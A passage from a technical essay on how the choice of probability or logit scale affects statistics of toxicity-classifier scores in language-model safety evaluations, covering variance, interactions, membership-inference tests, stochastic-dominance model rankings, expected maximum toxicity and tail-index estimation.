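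The probability scale also puts a ceiling on the variance. Every score p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is never larger than p. If m is the mean score, the mean of the squares is then at most m, and

Var(score) = mean of p² − m² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

The variance reaches this ceiling only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. A model with a mean score of 0.5 can have a standard deviation of up to 0.5, but with a mean of 0.003 the limit is 0.055. Model A's variance is 90% of its ceiling on the probability scale, while the variance of logits has no ceiling.

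As a result, a safer model often looks more consistent on the probability scale. Suppose the logits have a small spread and fine-tuning lowers each one by 2, which moves their average from −2 to −4 and leaves their spread unchanged. The slope p(1 − p) falls from 0.105 to 0.018, so the standard deviation of the probability scores shrinks to about a sixth of its original value.

Changing the scale can also reverse which of two models has the larger spread. If half of one model's outputs score 0.4 and half 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.1 in probability and 0.41 in logits. If another model's outputs are split evenly between 0.001 and 0.02, the standard deviations are 0.0095 and 1.51. The first model's standard deviation is about ten times the second's in probability but just over a quarter of it in logits.

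Differences in spread sometimes reflect a difference between distributions that no change of scale can remove. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007), a review of statistical methods with mostly medical examples, considers a treatment that adds the same amount to everyone's outcome. The distribution with the treatment is then a shifted copy of the distribution without it. If the two distributions are not shifted copies, an increasing transformation can make them shifted copies as long as their cumulative curves never cross, but no such transformation exists if the curves cross.

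The cumulative curves of two normal distributions with different variances always cross, but often so far out in the tail that the crossing has no practical meaning. Berrington de González and Cox suggest treating the crossing as meaningful if the difference in means divided by the difference in standard deviations is less than about 2 in absolute value. If fine-tuning changes a model's logits from a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, this ratio is 1 in absolute value, and the curves cross at a logit of −4, a score of 0.018. Fine-tuning lowers the scores in the bottom 84% of the distribution and raises them in the top 16%. For example, the share of outputs above a logit of −3 rises from 2.3% to 6.7%, an increase that an evaluator who sees only the lower mean logit would miss.

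### Effect sizes can change sign

Researchers often divide a difference between two means by a standard deviation to compare results across experiments with different units. The most common version, Cohen's d, uses a standard deviation pooled from both groups. The result still depends on whether the scores are probabilities or log-odds.

Cohen's d for models A and B, using the average of their two variances as the pooled variance, is 0.08 on the probability scale, where A is worse, and 1.85 on the logit scale, where B is worse. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one, so the difference is negligible on the probability scale and very large, in the opposite direction, on the logit scale.

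With 1,000 outputs from each model and the expected ten high scores from model A, the difference in mean probability is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance, while the difference in mean logits is 41 standard errors. The logit result is more certain because it mostly compares typical outputs, which are plentiful. The mean probability depends almost entirely on about ten outputs, and their number would vary from sample to sample. A precise difference in mean logits is therefore not evidence that the evaluator has measured rare failures precisely.

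The values of d on the two scales almost agree when the scores of both models lie close together, because the sigmoid is nearly a straight line across them. Its slope multiplies both the difference in means and the standard deviation, so it cancels out when one is divided by the other.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. An evaluator might ask, for instance, whether an adversarial prompt affects a model with safety training less than one without it. The answer can depend on the scale. In this invented example, all outputs in a cell have the same score:

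| | Ordinary prompt | Adversarial prompt | Rise in score | Rise in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 0.047 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 3 |
| With safety training | 0.0025 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 3 |

Safety training cuts the effect of the adversarial prompt to a tenth on the probability scale. On the logit scale, the prompt has the same effect on both models, and safety training lowers each score by three logits. Two effects can also be equal in probability but different in logits. For example, a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 is 1.65 logits, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.54 is 0.16 logits.

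Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. Their main example is a study of lung cancer by Gustavsson and colleagues. Compared with people who had neither smoked nor been exposed to asbestos, smokers had 21.7 times the risk, people exposed to asbestos 10.2 times, and people with both exposures 43.1 times. If the effects multiplied, the combined risk would be 221.3 times, significantly more than the study found. If they added, it would be 30.9 times, which was not significantly different from 43.1. The same data therefore show a negative interaction on the multiplicative scale but no clear interaction on the additive scale.

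Berrington de González and Cox conclude that such data can't settle which scale is right for the biology, since outside evidence for one scale is rarely available. Gustavsson and colleagues had a more practical question, which was whether asbestos-exposed smokers needed a special programme to help them quit. The number of extra cancers matters for this question, so the additive scale was appropriate, and on that scale there was no reason for a special programme.

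The same reasoning applies to the table above. If the scores are calibrated, the adversarial prompt produces about 45 extra harmful outputs per hundred without safety training and 4.5 with it, a difference that matters to users. But the equal rise in logits suggests that safety training may have shifted the classifier's scores without making the model more resistant to the attack. An evaluator who interprets the logits this way needs to argue why equal steps in logits correspond to equal changes in whatever causes the harm.

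The psychologist Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made this point about experiments that measure the probability of a response, such as a correct answer. He argued that a result is interesting only if it reflects some underlying component of a theory, so the researcher has to specify how that component maps onto the measured probability. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn that floor and ceiling effects can also make interactions appear or disappear on bounded scales. Toxicity scores have both a floor and a ceiling, and in most evaluations they are near the floor.

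Even a statistically significant interaction can depend on the choice of scale. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 observations in which two factors have additive effects on the logarithm of the outcome. The interaction is not significant in a regression on the logarithm (p = 0.57), but it is significant in a regression on the original outcome. A researcher who tries both scales and reports the more interesting result can therefore report a significant interaction even when the effects are additive on one of the scales.

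If an effect has opposite directions in two groups, no increasing transformation of the scale can remove the interaction, because such a transformation can't turn a rise into a fall. For example, Berrington de González and Cox cite a British study in which one type of hormone replacement therapy was linked to a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a lower risk in obese women.

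This guarantee holds when the analyst transforms each group's risk, as epidemiologists usually do. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024), which sets out separate tests for interactions on the difference, log-risk and log-odds scales, also transforms the probability rather than averaging the logits of individual scores. The guarantee does not hold when an evaluator compares mean logits. A reversal between two groups of prompts can then appear or vanish with the choice of scale, just as the difference between models A and B changes sign. Checking the reversal with medians or with the share of scores above a threshold avoids this problem.

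### A privacy test that needed the logit

The best controlled evidence for logits comes from privacy research. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for whether a given example was in a classifier's training data. The test summarises the classifier's confidence by a mean and a variance, so its success depends on using a scale where these two numbers describe the data well.

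For each dataset except the largest, they trained 256 extra classifiers, called shadow models, each on a random half of the data. Any given image was therefore in the training data of 128 shadow models and absent from that of the other 128. The test then works as follows:

1. Take the probability that each shadow model gives to the image's correct label, and convert it to a logit.
2. Fit one normal distribution to the logits from the models that trained on the image, and another to the logits from the models that did not.
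3. Compute the logit that the target classifier gives to the image, and divide its likelihood under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second. A high ratio suggests that the target trained on the image.

The full version is called "online". An "offline" version, which takes less compute, uses only the shadow models that did not train on the image and checks whether the target's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs.

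The normal fit depends on using logits. Confidences cluster near 0 or 1, and Carlini and colleagues found that the logits looked approximately normal, while the confidences and their logarithms, which give the cross-entropy loss, did not. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still gives this as the reason for using logits.

Carlini and colleagues added the parts of their test one at a time to see what each contributed. They measured the share of training examples that the test found while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the other examples. The table below starts with a simpler method based on average losses. The offline version subtracts the average loss of the models that did not train on the example. The online version subtracts the midpoint between that average and the average for the models that did. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs, Texas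 and Purchase are tables of records, and WikiText-103 is a collection of text.

| Dataset | Version | Averages of the loss | With logits | With logits and a normal fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Offline | 1.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Online | 1.7% | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Offline | 5.2% | 14.7% | 18.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Online | 7.4% | 2.8% | 24.1% |
| Texas | Offline | 8.8% | 19.0% | 24.6% |
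| Texas | Online | 14.9% | 8.4% | 33.2% |
| Purchase | Offline | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Purchase | Online | 2.7% | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| WikiText-103 | Offline | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| WikiText-103 | Online | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-10, using logits more than tripled the offline result but barely changed the online one. On CIFAR-100, Texas and Purchase, logits made the online version considerably worse unless the researchers also fitted normal distributions. Fitting normal distributions without logits often reduced performance too. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the two steps have to be used together.

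Two example images illustrate the offline gains. Suppose training raises the classifier's confidence in an easy image from 0.99 to 0.999 and in a hard one from 0.3 to 0.6. The loss falls by 0.009 for the easy image and by 0.69 for the hard one, so a single threshold for the change in loss would mostly pick out hard images. In logits, the changes are 2.3 and 1.25, which are much easier to compare. But when confidence is high, the logit also magnifies random differences between training runs, which may be why logits alone hurt the online version. The normal fit corrects for this magnification by accounting for each image's own variance.

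The scale should make no difference to a test that applies one threshold to the raw confidence of all images, because the logit keeps the images in the same order. Carlini and colleagues still found an increase from 0.0% to 0.1% on CIFAR-10, but random guessing would also achieve 0.1%. The increase probably came from ties between confidences that had rounded to 1.

The choice of scale also barely affected the AUC. Carlini and colleagues tried several measures of confidence within their full test on CIFAR-10, and the AUC was between 68% and 72% for all of them, although their results at low false-positive rates differed by orders of magnitude. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many with high false-positive rates, so an evaluator interested in rare events could easily conclude from it, wrongly, that the scale does not matter.

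These results concern one example scored by many trained classifiers, whereas an evaluation of a language model uses one trained classifier to score many different outputs. Even if each output's logit would follow a normal distribution across training runs, the logits of all outputs together could have any shape, because each output has its own centre. Model A's logits form two clusters 11.5 apart, and a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would make a score of 0.99 practically impossible. Carlini and colleagues fitted separate distributions to each example because examples differ so much. Their experiments therefore support using logits to describe repeated measurements of the same item, but not describing a whole batch of outputs by the mean and variance of its logits.

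### The formula matters too

Carlini and colleagues compared two ways of calculating the logit when a classifier has several classes. Here f is the probability of the correct class:

unstable: log(f) − log(1 − f)

stable: log(f) − log(sum of the probabilities of all other classes)

The formulas are mathematically equivalent because the probabilities add up to 1. But if f rounds to 1, the unstable formula takes the logarithm of zero. The stable formula still works, for the same reason that saving the probability of the "safe" verdict helps with a guard model. Carlini and colleagues found that the stable formula worked better in practice, but it requires the probabilities of all classes. They added a small constant inside each logarithm to avoid infinite values. In the unstable formula, this constant determines the logit of every saturated score, as a clipping value would.

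If the classifier's raw values are available, an even simpler measure, the correct class's raw value minus the highest raw value among the other classes, performs about as well. With only two classes, this difference is exactly the logit. Carlini and colleagues recommend it because it avoids the sigmoid-like step and its rounding errors.

### Testing the normal assumption

Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, checked how closely the logits in these privacy tests follow a normal distribution, using 254 shadow models for each of 12 combinations of dataset and network. He applied the Anderson–Darling test, which detects departures from normality, separately to the logits of models that had trained on an example and those that had not. If the logits were normal, about 5% of examples would fail by chance.

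For one CIFAR-10 network, 5.9% failed among models that had trained on the example and 6.5% among the others. The figures were 74.3% and 11.1% for a CIFAR-100 network, and 85.0% and 12.9% for a network trained on location data. The logit therefore makes some distributions almost perfectly normal but leaves others clearly non-normal, with the largest departures mostly among models that had trained on the example.

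Even so, the normal fit on logits did better than the alternatives. Brännvall compared it with exponential and gamma distributions fitted to the loss and with a beta distribution fitted to the confidence itself. The beta distribution is a natural choice for numbers between 0 and 1. These are the shares of training examples found at a false-positive rate of 1%, with 64 shadow models:

| Dataset | Exponential, loss | Gamma, loss | Beta, confidence | Normal, logit |
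|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.8% | 6.0% | 33.0% | 36.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 16.8% | 4.8% | 14.6% | 17.8% |
| Location | 4.1% | 5.4% | 11.2% | 35.5% |
| Purchase | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| Texas | 6.0% | 7.5% | 15.1% | 35.7% |

The normal distribution fit best on all six datasets, although sometimes only by a small margin. For the location network in this comparison, scores from models that had seen the example failed the normality test for 70.5% of examples, so the normal distribution can be the best of the four without being accurate. The AUC again reflected little of the difference, with the normal fit ahead of the beta fit by between 0.005 and 0.052. Brännvall points out that the comparison changes both the scale and the type of distribution, so it can't show how much of the advantage comes from the logit alone.

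Niu and colleagues checked whether their version of the test performs worse when the logits are less normal. They measured each example's normality with the Shapiro–Wilk test and divided the examples into three equal groups. From the most normal group to the least, the AUC fell from 73.0% to 71.7%, and the share of training examples found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 9.6% to 7.5%. They describe the decline as mild, but the second drop is a relative loss of about 22%, at the strict thresholds for which they designed the test.

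Scores can also be modelled on the probability scale. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, modelled the confidences with Dirichlet distributions, which extend the beta distribution to more than two classes. From these distributions they derived limits on how well an attacker could do, and their simulations agreed well with the limits. A bounded distribution can describe the crowding near 0 and 1 without the log-odds transformation, which makes scores of exactly 0 or 1 infinite.

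Estimating variances also takes enough data, even with logits. Carlini and colleagues found that with fewer than 64 shadow models, estimating one variance for all examples worked better than estimating one for each. With only four models, Niu and colleagues raised their AUC on CIFAR-100 from 67.6% to 86.0% by pooling variance estimates across altered copies of the same image. An evaluator who draws only a few continuations per prompt has the same difficulty estimating a variance for each prompt. Pooling is more defensible for logits than for probabilities, whose variance changes with the mean even when the spread of the logits is constant.

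## Worst-case averages, maxima and model rankings

Evaluators who worry about rare bad outputs often report tail value at risk (TVaR) or the expected maximum. Converting the scores to logits can reverse the ranking of two models on either statistic.

### The worst tenth and the worst hundredth

In the earlier example, 1% of model A's outputs score 0.99 and the rest 0.001, while all of model B's outputs score 0.005. The table gives each model's average score, first over all its outputs and then over its worst ones.

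| Outputs averaged | A, probability | B, probability | A, logit | B, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.011 | 0.005 | −6.79 | −5.29 |
| Worst 10% | 0.100 | 0.005 | −5.76 | −5.29 |
| Worst 5% | 0.199 | 0.005 | −4.61 | −5.29 |
| Worst 1% | 0.990 | 0.005 | 4.60 | −5.29 |

On the probability scale, model A is worse in every row. On the logit scale, it is worse only if the average covers less than the worst 7.1% of outputs. Model A's worst tenth contains nine scores of 0.001 for every score of 0.99. The score of 0.99 is 9.9 logits above model B's scores, but each score of 0.001 is 1.6 logits below them. The nine low scores total 14.5 logits below, which more than offsets the high score. The worst hundredth contains only scores of 0.99, so model A is worse there on both scales.

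More generally, the two scales agree on a TVaR comparison if one model's score is at least as high as the other's at every rank in the tail. Otherwise they can disagree, even when the tail is narrow. Suppose the worst hundredth of one model's outputs all score 0.98, while another model's worst hundredth is split evenly between 0.95 and 0.9999. The first model has the higher average in probability (0.980 against 0.975), but the second has the higher average in logits (6.1 against 3.9). This disagreement comes from outputs that are almost certainly toxic, whereas the one in model A's worst tenth came from harmless outputs.

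### Stochastic dominance

Economists use stochastic dominance to compare whole distributions. High classifier scores are bad, so the version for losses applies here. *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) defines that version with expected values. Let X and Y be the scores of random outputs from two models.

- **First order:** X dominates Y if E[g(X)] ≥ E[g(Y)] for every increasing function g. This is equivalent to X having a quantile at least as high as Y's at every level.
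- **Second order:** X dominates Y if E[g(X)] ≥ E[g(Y)] for every function g that is both increasing and convex. This is equivalent to X having a TVaR at least as high as Y's at every level.

With losses, the dominant model is the worse one. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) uses gains, so its second-order definition has concave functions instead of convex ones.

A strictly increasing transform h, such as the logit, preserves first-order dominance. If g is increasing, so is g(h(x)). When X dominates Y, the definition therefore gives E[g(h(X))] ≥ E[g(h(Y))] for every increasing g, so h(X) dominates h(Y). The same argument with the inverse of h proves the converse.

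For second-order dominance, g(h(x)) must also be convex. This is guaranteed if h is convex, but the logit is concave below 0.5, so second-order dominance in probability can fail to carry over to logits, as it does for models A and B. In probability, model A has the higher TVaR at every level, so it dominates model B to the second order. In logits, model A has the higher TVaR for the worst hundredth and model B for the worst tenth, so neither dominates.

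For positive quantities, *Nonparametric two-sample tests for increasing convex order* (2009) shows that only multiplication by a positive constant always preserves second-order dominance in both directions. Other transforms can preserve it in one direction. The sigmoid is convex where its output is below 0.5, so if all scores lie below 0.5, a model that is worse in logits by second-order dominance is also worse in probability. If all scores lie above 0.5, the implication runs from probability to logits.

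The result of a statistical test for first-order dominance can depend on the scale, even though dominance does not. *Modified Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney tests of stochastic dominance* (2022) gives an example with after-tax incomes from 1978 and 1986. One existing test rejected the hypothesis that the 1986 incomes dominated the 1978 incomes, but no longer rejected it at the 5% level after the incomes were squared.

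### Five models ranked by −log p

Nitsure and colleagues used stochastic dominance to rank five language models on RealToxicityPrompts. They chose about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts and sampled ten completions per prompt, or about 200,000 per model. They used Perspective to score each completion on six attributes, such as insult and threat, and converted every score p to −log p, so that larger values mean safer text.

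| Score p | −log p | −logit(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | −2.20 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −6.91 |

Taking −log p stretches differences between the scores of harmless texts, as the logit does, but compresses them for toxic texts, as the probability scale does, because −log p is approximately 1 − p when p is close to 1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.999 differ by 0.099 in probability, 0.104 in −log p and 4.7 in logits.

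This makes −log p even less sensitive than the logit to model A's toxic outputs. Over the worst tenth of outputs, −log p averages 6.22 for model A and 5.30 for model B, so model A looks safer. Model A looks riskier only if the average covers less than the worst 4.3% of outputs, whereas the threshold for logits is 7.1%.

Exact second-order dominance in log p would still be strong evidence. The probability and the logit are both increasing, convex functions of log p, so a model that is worse by second-order dominance in log p is also worse by second-order dominance on the other two scales.

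Exact dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample, so Nitsure and colleagues used a relaxed version. For first-order dominance, they compare the two models' quantiles and calculate a violation ratio:

violation ratio = squared quantile gaps that contradict the claim / all squared quantile gaps

A ratio of 0 means that the claim holds at every quantile. With two models, the relative test accepts the claim if the ratio is below 0.5. For the claim that model A is worse than model B, the ratio is 0.002 in probability, 0.72 in logits and 0.90 in −log p. The verdict therefore reverses between probability and the other two scales, although exact first-order dominance does not depend on the scale. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) argues that a measure of departures from dominance should not change under an increasing transform. The chance that a random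 output from one model scores higher than a random output from the other meets this requirement.

### A portfolio made of ranks

Nitsure and colleagues also combined the six attributes into one number per output, which they call a portfolio. They pool the outputs of all the models and calculate Fᵢ, the share of pooled outputs that are no safer than this one on attribute i. The portfolio is a weighted geometric mean of these shares:

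R = exp(λ₁ log F₁ + … + λ₆ log F₆)

The weights λ add up to 1. Since Fᵢ depends only on an output's rank, any strictly increasing transform of the safety scores leaves it unchanged, unless rounding creates ties. The portfolio and every statistic calculated from it, including TVaR, are therefore the same whether the evaluator starts from 1 − p, −log p or −logit(p).

With ranks, however, the distance between two outputs on one attribute is the share of pooled outputs between them, regardless of how severe either output is. With equal numbers of outputs from models A and B and a single attribute, model A's toxic outputs get a value of 0.005, model B's outputs 0.505 and model A's harmless outputs 1. The worst tenth then averages 0.90 for model A and 0.505 for model B, so model A again looks safer. It looks riskier only if the average covers less than about 2% of the outputs. Adding a third model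 to the pool would change all these values.

The table shows the rankings from the second-order test on the portfolio, with 1 as the safest model. Nitsure and colleagues scored the completions both alone and with their prompts.

| Prompts | Text scored | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | MPT-30B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Completion | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| All | Prompt and completion | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
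| Toxic | Completion | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Toxic | Prompt and completion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Non-toxic | Completion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Non-toxic | Prompt and completion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

For all prompts together, first- and second-order tests ranked the models in the same order. Ranking the models on each attribute separately and then merging the six rankings also gave that order. The separate tests use −log p and the portfolio uses ranks, so the combined ranking does not depend on which of the two is used. The experiment did not test plain probabilities or logits.

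The methods agreed less on the two halves of the data. For non-toxic prompts scored with their completions, one method ranked MPT-30B first and the other three ranked Llama 2 7B first. Falcon-40B came last on both halves under every method, but fourth or second on all prompts together. On a single attribute, this could not happen if Falcon-40B were worse than the other models at every quantile on both halves. So either the relaxed tests must be ranking some models whose quantile curves cross, or the change of pool must have affected the portfolio.

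Nitsure and colleagues conclude from the combined data that larger Llama models are more toxic. But Llama 2 70B was the safest of the five on toxic prompts when they scored the prompt and completion together, so this conclusion depends on the mix of prompts and on whether the prompt is scored with the completion.

Nitsure and colleagues also warn against ranking models by the mean minus the standard deviation, because the result can contradict second-order dominance. For identity attacks after non-toxic prompts, Llama 2 7B ranked first and MPT-30B second by this measure, but TVaR and the second-order test reversed the two. They attribute the disagreement to a fat tail of unsafe outputs. On the −log p scale, though, scores for unsafe outputs cannot fall below 0, while scores for safe outputs have no upper limit, so differences between harmless outputs may have contributed much of the standard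 deviation.

Rankings can also change when the classifier is updated. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study in which a later version of Perspective produced a different ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity benchmark of the HELM evaluation suite. On RealToxicityPrompts, the later version nearly halved the number of prompts labelled toxic. If retraining changed the order of the outputs as well as their scores, no conversion between scales could restore the original order.

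### Expected maximum toxicity

The expected maximum toxicity from RealToxicityPrompts was an early attempt to measure worst cases. Gehman and colleagues first generated 10,000 texts without a prompt from each of five models and estimated the expected maximum for smaller numbers of texts by repeated resampling. It passed 0.5 within 100 texts for all five models and 0.9 within 1,000 for most. With 25 continuations of each prompt, the expected maximum was 0.71 to 0.78 for toxic prompts and 0.49 to 0.58 for non-toxic ones.

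The maximum grows with the number of samples, so a comparison is fair only if every model gets the same number. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25 for PPLM, a detoxification method that steers GPT-2 with a toxicity classifier as it generates text, because it was so slow. PPLM had the lowest expected maximum on non-toxic prompts, 0.32, compared with 0.37 for a GPT-2 with extra training on non-toxic text.

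The number of samples could explain this lead. Gehman and colleagues also report that 17% of non-toxic prompts led PPLM to produce at least one toxic continuation, compared with 23% for the retrained GPT-2. If every prompt carried the same risk, increasing PPLM's samples from 10 to 25 would lower the chance of no toxic continuation from 0.83 to 0.83^2.5, or 0.63, and PPLM's figure would rise to 37%. Risks differ between prompts, so the true figure for 25 samples would lie between 17% and 37%, and PPLM could be better or worse than the retrained GPT-2.

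Researchers still report the metric in 2026, though not always with 25 samples:

- Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, kept 25 continuations but used Detoxify and prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech. Training GPT2-XL on rewritten text lowered its expected maximum from 0.54 to 0.20 for the kinds of toxicity covered in training. Detoxify also helped choose the rewritten texts, so part of the improvement may be specific to that classifier.
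- *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) reports the maximum for each prompt alongside the mean. One of its tests used only three completions per prompt, at a low temperature that makes them similar to one another.
- Zhang and colleagues, in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, found expected maxima between 0.81 and 0.86 for five base models on toxic prompts. With so little room below 1, the metric barely separates them.

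*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) instead reports the highest score on a test set of 4,000 prompts. Its detoxification method reduced the share of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's outputs scoring above 0.5 from 33.7% to 8.0%, but the maximum fell only from 0.944 to 0.902. In logits, the maximum fell from 2.8 to 2.2.

They also average the 50 highest scores, which is a TVaR for the worst 1.25% if each prompt has one response. This average fell from 0.864 to 0.666. The mean logits can't be calculated from these averages, but they must have been at least 1.85 and 0.69, because all 50 scores were above 0.5 in both cases and the logit is convex there.

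Ranking methods by their maximum score is unreliable because each maximum comes from a single output. When Zhang, Jiang and Zou compared their method with CMD, theirs had a smaller share of toxic outputs (11.4% against 14.4%) and a lower top-50 average (0.708 against 0.738), but a higher maximum (0.911 against 0.902).

Averaging the maxima over many prompts reduces noise, but the result depends on the scale. Suppose one model's highest score is 0.3 for every prompt, while another's is 0.001 for half of the prompts and 0.7 for the rest. The second model has the higher expected maximum in probability (0.35 against 0.30), but the first has the higher average in logits (−0.85 against −3.03).

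### What happens as the number of samples grows

The median maximum avoids this problem. If F(t) is the chance that one output scores at most t, the chance that all k independent outputs do so is F(t)^k. The median maximum is the value of t for which this equals one half:

F(t) = 0.5^(1/k)

It is therefore an ordinary quantile of the scores, at the 97.3% level for k = 25, and converts exactly between the scales.

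The table compares two imaginary models whose logits are normally distributed with a mean of −5 and standard deviations of 2 and 3. The second and third columns give the median maximum as a probability, with its logit in brackets.

| Samples | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 3 | Gap in probability | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.24 (−1.2) | 0.68 (0.8) | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 (1.4) | 0.990 (4.6) | 0.19 | 3.2 |
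| 100,000 | 0.976 (3.7) | 0.9997 (8.0) | 0.02 | 4.3 |

The gap in probability peaks at 0.48 with around 45 samples, then shrinks as both maxima approach 1. The gap in logits keeps growing because larger samples reach further into the tails, and the wider distribution's maximum rises faster.

The mean maximum, unlike the median maximum, depends on the scale used for averaging. For the wider distribution with 25 samples, the mean maximum is about 0.65 when averaged in probability. When averaged in logits it is about 0.9, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.71. The median maximum corresponds to a probability of 0.68 on both scales.

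Which gap is appropriate depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the scores are calibrated, the highest-scoring of 100,000 outputs is almost certainly toxic for both models, and the gap of 0.02 correctly reflects that. The gap of 4.3 logits shows that the distributions differ, but only if the classifier can still rank such extreme outputs meaningfully and the evaluator has stored the scores precisely enough.

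The share of outputs above a probability of 0.5 distinguishes the two models and avoids both difficulties. It is 0.6% for the narrower distribution and 4.8% for the wider one. These shares are the same on both scales and, apart from sampling error, don't depend on the number of samples.

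## What the transform does to the tail index

The tail index ξ depends on the gaps between the highest scores, and the logit transform changes those gaps. The same outputs can therefore have a clearly positive ξ as probabilities and a ξ of zero as logits. On the probability scale, even the sign of ξ can depend on the threshold above which the evaluator counts a score as extreme.

### Peaks over threshold

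The standard way to estimate ξ is the peaks-over-threshold method. The analyst chooses a high threshold u, keeps only the scores above it, and subtracts u from each. The results are the exceedances. The analyst then fits a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to them, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ:

P(exceedance > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape has three cases:

- **ξ > 0:** The tail is heavy. For large y the probability falls like a power of y, and there is no upper end. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite.
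- **ξ = 0:** The formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail.
- **ξ < 0:** The tail stops at a finite upper end, where y = σ/|ξ|. With ξ = −1, the exceedances are uniformly distributed.

The method rests on a limit theorem, restated by Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004) in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*. As the threshold rises, the distribution of the exceedances approaches a GPD if and only if the maxima of large samples, suitably rescaled, also approach a limiting distribution. Most textbook distributions meet this condition, but the theorem doesn't specify how high a finite threshold must be. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 procedures for choosing one. They note that the choice strongly affects the results and that analysts often ignore the uncertainty it introduces.

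Analysts usually fit the GPD by maximum likelihood, the method that Smith (1987), in *Estimating Tails of Probability Distributions*, studied in detail. With n exceedances, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about

(1 + ξ) / √n

For 1,500 exceedances, this is 0.026 if ξ is 0 and 0.052 if ξ is 1. The formula covers only sampling error and assumes that the threshold is high enough for the GPD to fit.

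It also requires ξ to be above −1/2. When ξ is negative, the upper end of the distribution depends on the parameters, so a small change in them can make an observed score impossible. Bücher and Segers (2016), in *On the maximum likelihood estimator for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution*, proved that for the closely related distribution of maxima, a smoothness property that the usual theory relies on holds only if the shape parameter is above −1/2.

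Drees and colleagues point out that the likelihood has no maximum if the tail index is allowed below −1, because it grows without limit as the fitted upper endpoint approaches the highest observation. Software therefore has to restrict its search, and an estimate of −1 may only mean that the search reached the limit of the permitted range. The standard error formula gives exactly zero at −1, which could be mistaken for perfect precision.

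### One distribution, two signs

The following derivation shows why probabilities cause trouble for this method. Suppose that the logits have an exponential tail with rate λ, so that P(logit > x) = Ce^(−λx) for large enough x. A score exceeds s exactly when its logit exceeds log(s/(1 − s)), which gives

P(score > s) = C e^(−λ log(s/(1−s))) = C ((1 − s)/s)^λ

On the logit scale, the exceedances are exponential at every threshold within this tail, with ξ = 0 and σ = 1/λ. On the probability scale, the result depends on the size of s:

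- While s is small, 1 − s is nearly 1 and the probability is about C s^(−λ). This looks like a heavy tail with ξ = 1/λ.
- When s is close to 1, the probability is about C(1 − s)^λ. This is a tail that ends at 1, with ξ = −1/λ.

With λ = 1, for example, 49.5% of the outputs that score above 0.01 also score above 0.02, and 9.1% score above 0.1. A heavy tail with ξ = 1 would give 50% and 10%. Of the outputs that score above 0.99, 49.7% score above 0.995 and 9.9% above 0.999. A uniform distribution, with ξ = −1, would also give 50% and 10%.

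A fit uses all the scores above the threshold, so its estimate of ξ reflects both patterns. The table gives the value that the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches as the sample grows, calculated from the likelihood equations for λ = 1.

| Threshold | ξ from probabilities | ξ from logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.65 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |

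With 1,500 exceedances above 0.01, the standard error of ξ is 0.048 and the 95% interval runs from 0.77 to 0.96. Neither reflects the fact that ξ approaches −1 as the threshold rises. The fitted GPD also puts 0.6% of the exceedances above a score of 1, which is impossible for a probability.

A ξ near −1 on the probability scale is not evidence of saturation. Zhou attributes such estimates to a lump of scores at or just below the maximum. A lump can produce them, but the derivation shows that they also occur without one. With λ = 1, scores become steadily rarer all the way up to 1, and about 2% fewer fall between 0.99 and 1 than between 0.98 and 0.99.

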